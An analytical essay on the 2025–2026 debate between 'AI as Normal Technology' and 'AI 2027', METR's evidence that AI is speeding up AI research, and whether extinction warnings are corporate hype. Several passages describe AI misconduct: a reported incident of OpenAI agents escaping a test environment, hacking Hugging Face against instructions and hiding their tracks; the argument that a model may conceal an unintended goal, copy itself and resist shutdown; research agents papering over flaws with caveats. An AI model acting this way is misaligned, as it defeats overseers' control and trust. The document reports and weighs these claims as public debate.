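Narayanan and Kapoor set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They were already known for *AI Snake Oil*, a book about AI that cannot do what its sellers promise. In September 2025 they renamed their newsletter from *AI Snake Oil* to *AI as Normal Technology* and restated their core thesis there. They argue that AI brings benefits and harms when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it, and that many steps separate a better model from a changed society. In their view, people can intervene at each step, even if AI starts improving itself. Narayanan and Kapoor deny being AI sceptics and say they could be mistaken for sceptics only in Silicon Valley.

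Narayanan described four steps in a July 2026 keynote to machine learning researchers, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). Researchers improve models, companies turn the models into products, early users learn to work with them, and organisations rebuild themselves around the products. He expects this last step to take decades. When electricity arrived, factory owners first tried replacing the steam engine with an electric generator, which did not work. They took about 40 years to learn that they could send power wherever they wanted it and arrange the building around an assembly line. In software, Narayanan thinks coding was only about a third of the job, and that AI is not shrinking the rest, which is deciding what to build and answering for what one releases.

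The rival scenario, *AI 2027*, also came out in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *AI 2027* describes a leading company automating AI research during 2027. Better AI does better research, which produces still better AI. This loop, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, soon leads to superintelligence. In one of the scenario's two endings, the AI kills everyone.

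The AI Futures Project replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor had studied the most cautious users, such as hospitals choosing software to detect sepsis, when the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. It cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their hospitals. The adopters who matter most to the project's scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces, and AI companies need no persuading. The project also doubted that learning from the real world has to be slow. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, but a teenager learns to drive in a few months. It attributed the delay to how much data current AI needs, and argued that future AI may need less.

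The forecasters are right that slow adoption in hospitals would not stop an AI company from using AI to build better AI. What happens after that is less clear. A company that has automated its own research still needs clinical trials to test a drug, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that obstacles like this limit an AI's power as well as its usefulness. The forecasters expect superintelligence to help overcome these obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies. Today's systems provide little evidence for or against this political prediction.

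### What the two teams agreed on

In July 2025 members of both teams attended a two-day workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where they tried to find strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, then drafted a joint essay, which the two teams revised and published in Asterisk that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Much of it concerns "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can learn, adapt, act on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can therefore do almost everything people do, but faster and more cheaply.

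The essay lists eleven agreements, of which the first five are mainly predictions.

| What both teams expected in November 2025 | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Until strong AGI arrives, AI is a normal technology. Automating parts of AI research speeds up the whole, "but not dramatically so" | Under strain: progress at one leading company may have doubled in pace |
| Strong AGI, if anyone deploys it within a decade, would not be a normal technology | Nothing to score yet |
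| AI may match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | On course, and early in mathematics |
| Strong AGI probably does not arrive before 2029, and AI may still fail at simple tasks such as booking a flight | Open, but the AI 2027 team has since moved its forecasts much earlier |
| In early 2029 AI still cannot independently discover new science (part of the same agreement) | Overtaken in 2026 |
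| AI matters at least as much as the internet | Too early to score |

The other six agreements are mostly about policy. Both teams think alignment (training AI to behave in line with people's values and expectations) is unsolved, and they want other defences in place in case it stays that way. They would keep current AI from controlling nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to check them, and the law to protect whistleblowers, and they want governments to employ people who understand the technology. They also think that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, and that a secret intelligence explosion (rapid self-improvement that a company hides from the public) would be dangerous.

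The two teams agree on a lot, given that one fears superintelligence and the other thinks the idea incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They still disagree about how strong AGI could come about. Kokotajlo's team expects it to follow quickly once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think no laboratory can build it just by making models bigger, because it would have to learn from the outside world, which takes time. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. They also accept that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the decade, the normal-technology view has failed or is no longer useful. This condition gives readers a way to test the thesis, which matters because Narayanan and Kapoor had warned them not to change their minds about it over a disappointing product or a new breakthrough.

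### A year of results

The joint predictions succeeded most clearly in mathematics. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard math problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

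High scores can mislead, as the joint essay warned. An example is SWE-bench Verified, a version of one of the coding benchmarks the essay names. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

The shared expectation about new science was proved wrong with more than two years left to run. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about which approximations computers can find efficiently. The same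 month Anthropic described in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) how an internal Claude model had found an algorithm that refutes another long-standing assumption about hard problems. The model found the core of the algorithm with no human input, which fits any reasonable reading of "independently".

One could object that mathematics, unlike laboratory science, produces proofs that a computer can check. Narayanan made a similar distinction in July 2026. He allowed for a few counterexamples in narrow areas such as Erdős's problems, but thought language models seemed nowhere close to the great insights that connect distant fields. His distinction became harder to defend in October. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the AI's proof introduced a completely new construction.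 It is still unclear whether AI can be as inventive when it has to wait for experiments.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is METR's estimate of how long skilled people need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

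The measure has known weaknesses. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her January forecasts looked much too conservative, because the best model's horizon had risen from about five hours to about twelve. But the plausible range for the newer figure was 5.3 to 66 hours. In April, Timothy B. Lee wrote in his newsletter Understanding AI that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact, since the newest model could solve some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little room to measure its ability. He also pointed out that METR's tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, unlike much of what people do at work. METR has since added longer tasks, which helps with the measurement problem, and some more open-ended ones.

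METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) bears more directly on self-improvement. METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other AI developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

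A hype critic can fairly object that the public has to take this largely on trust. The evidence concerns the progress of one company, which decided what to withhold and had recently sold shares to the public. This doesn't show that METR is wrong, but it does show that the complaint about exaggerated results is as strong as it was when the systems were less capable. People who fear extinction have as much reason to want to see the evidence as people who fear a bubble, and perhaps more.

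In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI 2027 team (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) called the estimate the biggest single reason for their new forecasts. They calculate that AI now makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which puts the real world five months ahead of their scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. They all now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than employ the best in the world without AI. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Anyone near the top of that range has given up the joint prediction that strong AGI will probably not arrive before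 2029.

These forecasts have changed a lot. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen's median dates for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031. By the time of the joint essay, they had slipped to 2030, 2035 and 2033. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then brought Kokotajlo's date for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) conceded "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from task length, because nobody knows what length would amount to a fully automated programmer. The team deserves credit for publishing its revisions in both directions, but the current dates are provisional too.

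Faster AI research does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. Davidson argues that the doubling rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks, but that a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks self-improvement this soon would quite likely kill everyone, puts more weight on the fact that METR has seen no such bottleneck. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) states that a simple extrapolation leaves less than a year.

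Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts rest on Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole goes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. For example, if AI speeds up half the work a hundredfold, the whole goes slightly less than twice as fast. METR's estimate is therefore consistent with AI taking over the whole research process, but also with AI having nearly finished the easy half and making no progress on the rest.

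### Work that is hard to check

If AI gets stuck, it will most likely be on work whose quality no computer can score. Companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in mathematics and coding but much harder for tasks like choosing a research direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of METR's tests of judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

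Epoch AI had published similar results three days earlier, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Its staff gave six recent models tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index, yet Astra averaged 65% on the real tasks, 17 points below Fable. This gap supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that benchmark scores are weak evidence about performance in real jobs, since an employer choosing by the index would have missed it. But the results also count against the view that the models are useless, because two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing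 a data centre.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026) reports a more demanding test by Narayanan and Kapoor's own team. The team gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars of computing credit and six days. The researchers who had written those papers reviewed the agents' work and rejected both attempts. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. When the agents' own automated reviews found problems, the agents added caveats instead of changing course. Both attempts ended with more than half of the credit unspent.

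Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that they are known for one side of this argument. They recruited co-authors who did not all share their views, and those co-authors still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or were just unable to use feedback.

Unreliability is another reason a capable model may not make a good employee. A benchmark score of 70% can mean that an agent always succeeds at 70% of the tasks, in which case a company can safely hand those tasks over. It can also mean that the agent fails unpredictably three times in ten at every task. Narayanan said in his keynote that none of the agent benchmarks his team had examined distinguished between the two. His team found that reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points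 over about two years, while accuracy rose dramatically.

Narayanan and Kapoor's most recent essay reflects how far their position has moved. In September 2025 they wrote that the AI community was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation on 10 November 2026, and one of its main tasks is to measure progress towards self-improvement. They write that they take the possibility seriously but see "a growing chasm" between what AI does on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. The evidence so far supports them on that gap and on reliability. Their claim that adaptation takes decades has barely been tested, because too little time has passed. Their position is most vulnerable on self-improvement, where a few more results like METR's would seriously weaken their argument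 about bottlenecks.

### The charge that the left isn't looking

In February 2026, Dan Kagan-Kans accused left-wing intellectuals of dismissing AI's capabilities. His Transformer article, *The left is missing out on AI*, quoted The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and N+1, all describing chatbots as machines that rearrange or predict words without thinking. Doctorow calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". Kagan-Kans traced the idea to Bender and compared its use to conservative arguments about climate change, which point out that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere. That sounds too little to matter until one learns what carbon dioxide does. He argued that "It only predicts the next word" is similarly misleading, because training a model to predict words across millions of different cases probably forces it to build representations of the world. He also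 noted that N+1 had forecast a stall in progress weeks before three much stronger models came out.

Kagan-Kans granted that people had reasons for distrust. The technology industry had spent the previous decade promoting cryptocurrency, and its executives were building AI while saying it might destroy the world. He also named exceptions on the left, including Senator Bernie Sanders, who was warning loudly about AI.

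The reply *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* rejected the charge and described Transformer as an effective altruist newsletter. At Aftermath, a self-described "hard leftist and gadget lover" responded to the wider suggestion that the left hates technology. Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, agreed that progressives risked losing the political battle over AI and said they needed a consistent message. A historian commenting under the original article thought Kagan-Kans had the wrong academics in mind. Scholars in the humanities, the historian wrote, worry less about whether chatbots work than about students who use them before learning to think for themselves. The historian called the belief that ChatGPT gets everything wrong "cope".

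Hype critics were still divided at the end of the year. In November the historian Lee Vinsel, who coined "criti-hype", told a conference that people are taking up generative AI in the most normal way imaginable. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) calls it boring. A few days later, in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, the education technology writer Audrey Watters (2026) attacked the whole idea of normality. She says AI does not work as advertised, and she thinks people who predict extinction vastly exaggerate what it can do. But her main objection, which does not depend on AI working badly, is that the word "normal" makes the spread of AI sound like inevitable progress, when people with power are choosing it and others could refuse.

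Bender and Hanna's complaint does depend on how capable AI is, at least where they say it has little use, and the evidence of 2026 has weakened that part of their argument most. A proof can be correct whether or not the system that found it understood anything. Bender can keep her claim about meaning, because it is a claim in principle that no test result could refute. But the claim then implies little about what a system can do, so it gives no reassurance about danger. A program could shut down a power grid without knowing what "grid" means. Critics who want to answer Kagan-Kans would do better to start where the historian did, with the harm that AI can do in schools and workplaces when it works.

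## The charge that extinction warnings are themselves hype

Many hype critics respond to extinction warnings by asking who gains from them. They suspect that a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful. If the warnings are only a way to promote AI, the existential-risk community is advertising for the industry and cannot be the critics' ally.

### What Vinsel meant by criti-hype

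Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, and defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He argued that journalists, film-makers and academics were repeating firms' claims about their inventions but presenting them as threats instead of promises. His targets included the Netflix film *The Social Dilemma* and Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. Social media companies tell advertisers that they can steer people's behaviour, and a critic who warns that they can do so has repeated the sales claim without checking it. Vinsel added that academics had an incentive to join in, because funders paid for research on the ethics of whatever technology was supposed to be coming next.

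He still held this view three years later. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* introduces a 2024 essay in which Vinsel complained that progressive academics publicly condemn the harms of technology but spend their research time on hyped inventions that hardly anyone uses yet and that are harming nobody.

The word "criti-hype" soon came to cover people with something to sell. VICE's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode with Vinsel, applied it to stories of AI firing nuclear missiles and remarked that such stories are what "people tell you when they're selling something". By September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had put extinction in the headlines, writers on the left were using the word mainly for warnings from AI companies and their staff. Leigh Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, defines the term as they now use it: criticism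 that wildly exaggerates a technology's power and so benefits the big companies.

In the 2021 use, the critic was a dupe who gained little from the mistake. In the newer use, the speaker may own shares in the company selling the product, which makes the accusation more serious and harder to prove. Under either use, a warning is criti-hype only if its claims are inflated, so applying the label doesn't show that they are. For example, saying that a new virus could kill millions is not hype if it is true.

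### The argument in *The AI Con* and in Jacobin

Phillips describes Emily Bender and Alex Hanna as perhaps the most vocal proponents of the charge. In *The AI Con* (2025) their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A language model puts together likely sequences of words and understands none of them.
2. Such a program has no mind with which to want or plan anything, so stories in which it turns on humanity do not describe any machine that exists or is on its way.
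3. People who predict extinction and people who predict paradise share one mistaken belief, in a coming machine of enormous power. Bender and Hanna see them as two sides of the same coin.
4. That belief helps the companies, because it makes their products look mightier than they are and draws attention away from the people those products already hurt.

The first two steps are meant to show that the warnings are false, and the other two explain why a false idea has spread so widely. The order is reasonable, but the explanation depends entirely on the refutation, which has the weakness already described, that a system can do damage without understanding anything. Without the first two steps, the argument is only an observation about who benefits, and rejecting a belief because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

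Richard Seymour's essay in Jacobin spends more time on the extinction argument itself, which he traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In this argument, a machine can become more capable without acquiring good goals. During training it may pick up a goal that nobody intended, and it then has a reason to hide that goal until it is strong enough to act. In time it might copy itself to other computers, take over biological laboratories and military systems, and pay people to carry out a plan they do not understand.

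Seymour objects that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. He describes it as a fixed function that runs when somebody uses it, with no inner life and no existence between uses. Researchers who speak of its goals are adopting what philosophers call the intentional stance, which means treating a thing as if it had aims because that predicts its behaviour well. This is harmless as long as everyone remembers that the "goal" is a regularity in the output. Criti-hype, he argues, depends on mistaking that regularity for a cause inside the machine that can produce further goals, such as staying alive or gathering resources.

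He is right that the inference needs more support than it often gets. A model that behaves in a test as if it wanted something does not necessarily have a will to survive. But the danger can be described without assuming inner goals. A chess program protects its queen without having feelings about it, because keeping the queen tends to help it win. If training produces a system that reliably picks steps leading to some result, and being switched off would prevent that result, the system will also tend to pick steps that avoid being switched off. Whether real systems behave this way outside the laboratory is an empirical question that the thermostat example does not answer.

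The picture of a function that runs only when called also fits agents badly, since they keep notes, use other software and work for long periods. Phillips recounts an incident from the summer of 2026 in which a large group of OpenAI agents got out of a test environment, reached the internet against explicit instructions, worked together to hack the AI development platform Hugging Face and tried to cover their tracks. Seymour writes that any goals a model had would be human purposes "reflected passively in its functional design", but these agents did something that people had told them not to do. The technology journalist Brian Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, replies that such systems act as they do because people programmed and directed them, and that the companies let it happen. He may well be right about who is to blame, but a company can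 be at fault for an accident that it did not foresee and could not stop.

In a post on X that Phillips quotes, Seymour had called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and said that the industry had been making such claims for more than a decade "as a PR game". But in Jacobin he writes that he does not doubt the good faith of Coxon or of Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who backed him. He argues that their warning can still be a sales pitch because the danger justifies the company. If AI could end the world, the reasoning goes, conscientious people had better build it before reckless ones do, and they will need a great deal of money. Such fears were part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a rival to Google's DeepMind. This is a better account than the idea that frightened customers buy more chatbots, because it explains how someone can sincerely fear a technology and still raise billions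 to build it.

Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay in Prospect's November 2026 issue, thinks the industry has come to believe its own story. He argues that Silicon Valley cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions are beyond the rest of us, drawing on a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines. Politicians and journalists, he says, are poorly equipped to question scientists and technologists, so they let the industry set the terms. His example is a BBC *Newsnight* interview in which the presenter could only say "Wow. Oh my god" when Geoffrey Hinton called a risk of extinction above 10% "not unreasonable".

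That exchange supports Ball's complaint about journalism rather well, but his history of the extinction story supports his argument less. The essay's subtitle calls extinction a story "imposed by the AI industry itself", yet Ball's own list of people who told it early includes the philosopher Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking. The industry did not invent the story, though it repeated it and gained from it.

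### Three alleged motives

Critics disagree about how AI companies gain from extinction warnings. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026) distinguishes three accusations: that the companies use the warnings to sell their product, to hide present harms, or to win rules that shut out their rivals. He rejects all three, but the division is useful because different facts would bear on each.

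| Alleged motive | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the product | Sales or investor material that presents the danger as proof of power; investors who say it persuaded them | Warnings that cost the company sales or delay its products |
| Hiding present harms | Internal plans to change the subject; warnings that regularly follow bad news about the company | Warnings that rest on the company's own failures |
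| Winning rules that shut out rivals | Proposals that require what the company already does, at a cost newcomers cannot bear | Support for rules that bind the largest companies hardest and that government enforces |

Merchant calls the first of these "doom marketing", by which he means impressing investors, partners, consumers and the state with a product's power. Paris Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, likewise says that tales of rogue agents win press coverage and impress investors. Michael Serazio, who studies media and culture at Boston College, makes the most careful version of the argument in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). Coxon had written that the fear inside the companies "is not a marketing stunt", and Serazio answers that a warning can be sincere and still advertise. He argues that the most valuable companies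 in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end the species.

The main evidence for this charge is that the alarm spread while OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, says the companies treated Coxon's post as a chance to present themselves as the market's cautious leaders just when they needed capital. Raising capital is a plausible motive for the companies to join in, but it cannot have been the motive for Coxon, who had left. The timing also does not show that the prospect of extinction attracted investors.

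The companies' advertising counts against the charge. Serazio has studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes including efficiency and the empowerment of entrepreneurs. The advertisements he describes show AI organising a book club or helping with a child's fan letter. He explains that companies have to make an unpopular technology feel authentic before people will let it into their lives. If so, extinction warnings seem a strange way to promote it. Investors might respond differently from television viewers, and Anthropic's share prospectus is the obvious place to look. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, noticed that what the company tells investors there differs from its other rhetoric. Proof that the prospectus offers danger as a reason to buy shares would be much better evidence for the charge than a coincidence of dates. The pitch that newspapers reported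 in August was about more than $30 trillion in potential revenue.

In *Dear AI Companies*, Cal Newport asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a glossy report which warns that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and which adds that nothing can be done while less careful carmakers exist. He calls the AI version "doom trolling". The comparison is meant to embarrass the AI companies, but it also complicates the theory that their warnings are marketing, because Ford's report would ruin its sales. A warning can help sell a product only if the harm comes from the quality the customer is paying for, as with an explosive that could level a building. The companies' critics therefore have to argue that AI resembles the explosive more than the truck. That is true of software that finds security flaws, but the comparison fits less well for a system whose makers say they may be unable to control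 it, because a business that buys an assistant wants one that follows instructions.

The second accusation comes from Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team. She told the Associated Press that "once again we're talking about existential risk" while other dangers get less attention, and pointed out that armed forces already use AI to kill people. She thinks Silicon Valley is more comfortable with unproven threats than with questions about surveillance, warfare and the environmental impact of data centres. That would be an advantage to the companies, but showing that it motivates their warnings would require more evidence, such as internal messages or a pattern of warnings released to bury bad news. The 2026 alarm itself grew partly out of bad news for the companies. Merchant lists frequent headlines about AI models going rogue among the reasons Coxon's post spread so widely,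 and some of those headlines concerned break-ins by the companies' own agents. A firm that wanted to keep its security failures quiet would probably not have chosen this subject. The theory that extinction warnings are a distraction is more plausible for harms unrelated to extinction, such as the working conditions of the people who label training data.

Critics have the most evidence for the third accusation, because the proposals are public. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He proposed independent evaluators inside every leading laboratory, common safety standards among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with China. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) says he believes that Amodei means what he writes, but that the concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions",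 since Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. Karpf also says that every proposal benefits Anthropic. The company was ahead in the race it wanted to slow, and it wanted government to require the kind of testing it already did.

Karpf is at his best when he disputes Amodei's comparison of evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks. He replies that bank supervisors are there because the law requires it, and that they are backed by the threat of large fines. Evaluators invited by a company, he argues, will work beside colleagues who earn several times as much, and will sooner or later apply for jobs there. He expects them to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron. He also cites a critic who says that Anthropic can revoke any authority held over it by METR, the evaluator Amodei names. Anthropic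 heavily redacted METR's October report, which gives this criticism some weight.

Other critics agree about who should write the rules. Timothy Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. The investigative journalist Judd Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called Amodei's remedies relatively toothless, and on 18 September saw no real indication that Anthropic was slowing down. (By the end of the month, OpenAI was telling reporters that it had paused training of its most advanced models.) Legum's complaint is hard to reconcile with the accusation that the rules are meant to keep rivals out, because rules too weak to restrain anybody will not keep anybody out. Both can be true only if the rules are a light burden for a company that already complies and a heavy one for a company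 that does not. The rules would not obviously give Anthropic an edge over its main competitors either, since Sam Altman and Elon Musk both welcomed the plan. The more likely losers would be newcomers and the public, if the plan replaced stricter law.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. That is some evidence of consistency, but Karpf asks what kind of regulation it has been calling for.

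### Two replies, from Alexander and from the left

Alexander is not neutral. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, rewriting the team's material as a readable story, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the witnesses in his essay, led that project. By the standard the essay defends, these ties are a reason to check Alexander's claims.

He thinks the corporate stories are unusually easy to disprove. Part of his case is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company ties. More than half put the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. He also cites Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun. Of the three, only LeCun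 says he isn't worried, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

The survey is strong evidence that the fear isn't confined to people with a financial stake in AI. It is weaker evidence that outsiders worry "just as" much as insiders, because Alexander reports combined figures and doesn't compare the two groups. People who already worry about AI may also be more willing to answer a survey about it. Alexander also says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, which is true of Hinton only after he left Google.

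Alexander then notes that Amodei was debating how superintelligence might destroy humanity with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and Amodei did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and that he hoped to get them to cooperate. The same year he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley gave the executives a presentation on how a coalition of laboratories might avert a "catastrophic" race and eventually work with an international body. Alexander cites Hedley's account, from The New Yorker, that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

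That scene is better evidence than the 2013 transcript because it shows an executive who badly wanted money hearing the case for caution and failing to see how it would help the business. It also shows that the central idea of Amodei's 2026 plan, an agreement among rival laboratories, is older than the company that Karpf thinks would profit from it. But people can put an old belief to a new use. Amodei's views in 2013 don't explain why Anthropic and OpenAI spoke out together in September 2026, or show whether the details of the plan suit Anthropic. Seymour could even cite the chronology in support of his own account, in which the fear came first and the companies grew out of it. Believing that AI will be overwhelmingly powerful makes people more likely both to found AI companies and to be afraid of AI.

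Finally, Alexander names people who gave up money. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Coxon probably gave up millions. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a safety nonprofit, and later estimated a 50% chance of doom soon after human-level AI. These people had a financial reason not to give warnings, so it is hard to dismiss what they say as sales talk, but their example doesn't show that colleagues who stayed and kept their shares are sincere.

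Together, these points refute the claim that the industry made the fear up, which is roughly what Seymour wrote on X. They do little to answer the more careful critics. Serazio, Karpf and Seymour, in a Jacobin essay, all accept that the people giving the warnings believe them, but argue that the companies profit anyway. Alexander's title denies a plot that these critics had stopped alleging.

Phillips writes from the left, and Jacobin published his essay in the same month as Seymour's. He understands why the charge sounds reasonable. Many of the same people and investors had promoted cryptocurrency and the Metaverse, and earlier predictions of doom had come and gone, from overpopulation to a fear that a particle accelerator would create black holes that would swallow the earth. But he points out that the moral of "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" is that false alarms make people slow to react to a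 real wolf, not that there are no wolves. He argues that the "plausibility of deliberate or unwitting criti-hype should not substitute for examining evidence."

Phillips's evidence is a little different from Alexander's. He cites Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, on the risk to banks, and the British government's AI Security Institute on cyberattacks. Neither source sells AI. Phillips acknowledges that these examples don't concern extinction, but says one need not find extinction plausible to think that advanced AI could be far more dangerous than the critics allow. A hype critic could accept all of this and still doubt that AI will cause extinction, but would then find it harder to dismiss every report of a dangerous capability as advertising.

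### What a speaker's interest tells a listener

A little probability makes it clearer how much a motive should count. How far a warning ought to change somebody's mind depends on how much more likely the speaker is to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)

A company's motive to warn of extinction can make its warning useless as evidence of danger, but it can't make the warning evidence of safety. People treat it as evidence of safety when they hear of the company's interest and conclude that there is nothing to fear. To use invented numbers, suppose a reader puts the danger at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. If Anthropic would issue its warning whether or not the danger was real, because warnings are good for business, the reader should stay at 5%. If an academic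 with nothing to sell is four times as likely to raise the alarm when the danger is real as when it isn't, that alarm should move the reader's odds to 4 to 19, or about 17%.

The same calculation limits how much Alexander's survey can show. Many of the 1,580 researchers have read the same few books and talked to the same colleagues, so each additional opinion adds less than the one before, and the thousandth may add almost nothing. Their combined testimony would be overwhelming if each had studied the question separately.

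Sincerity doesn't make a warning correct. Many of those who predicted the disasters on Phillips's list were sincere too. Ball quotes Bender's lament about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", and the evidence about equity and dates doesn't address her objection. Whether a system with the wrong goals could defeat every government on earth is partly a question about war, disease, politics and supply chains, and knowing how to train language models gives a researcher no special authority on those subjects. Insiders are much better witnesses about their own employers. Hubinger is well placed to know whether Anthropic is on track to a plan for superintelligence, and his statement that it is "not clearly on track" does the company no credit. His figure of more than 10% is a different sort of judgement, and readers have good reason to believe it less firmly.

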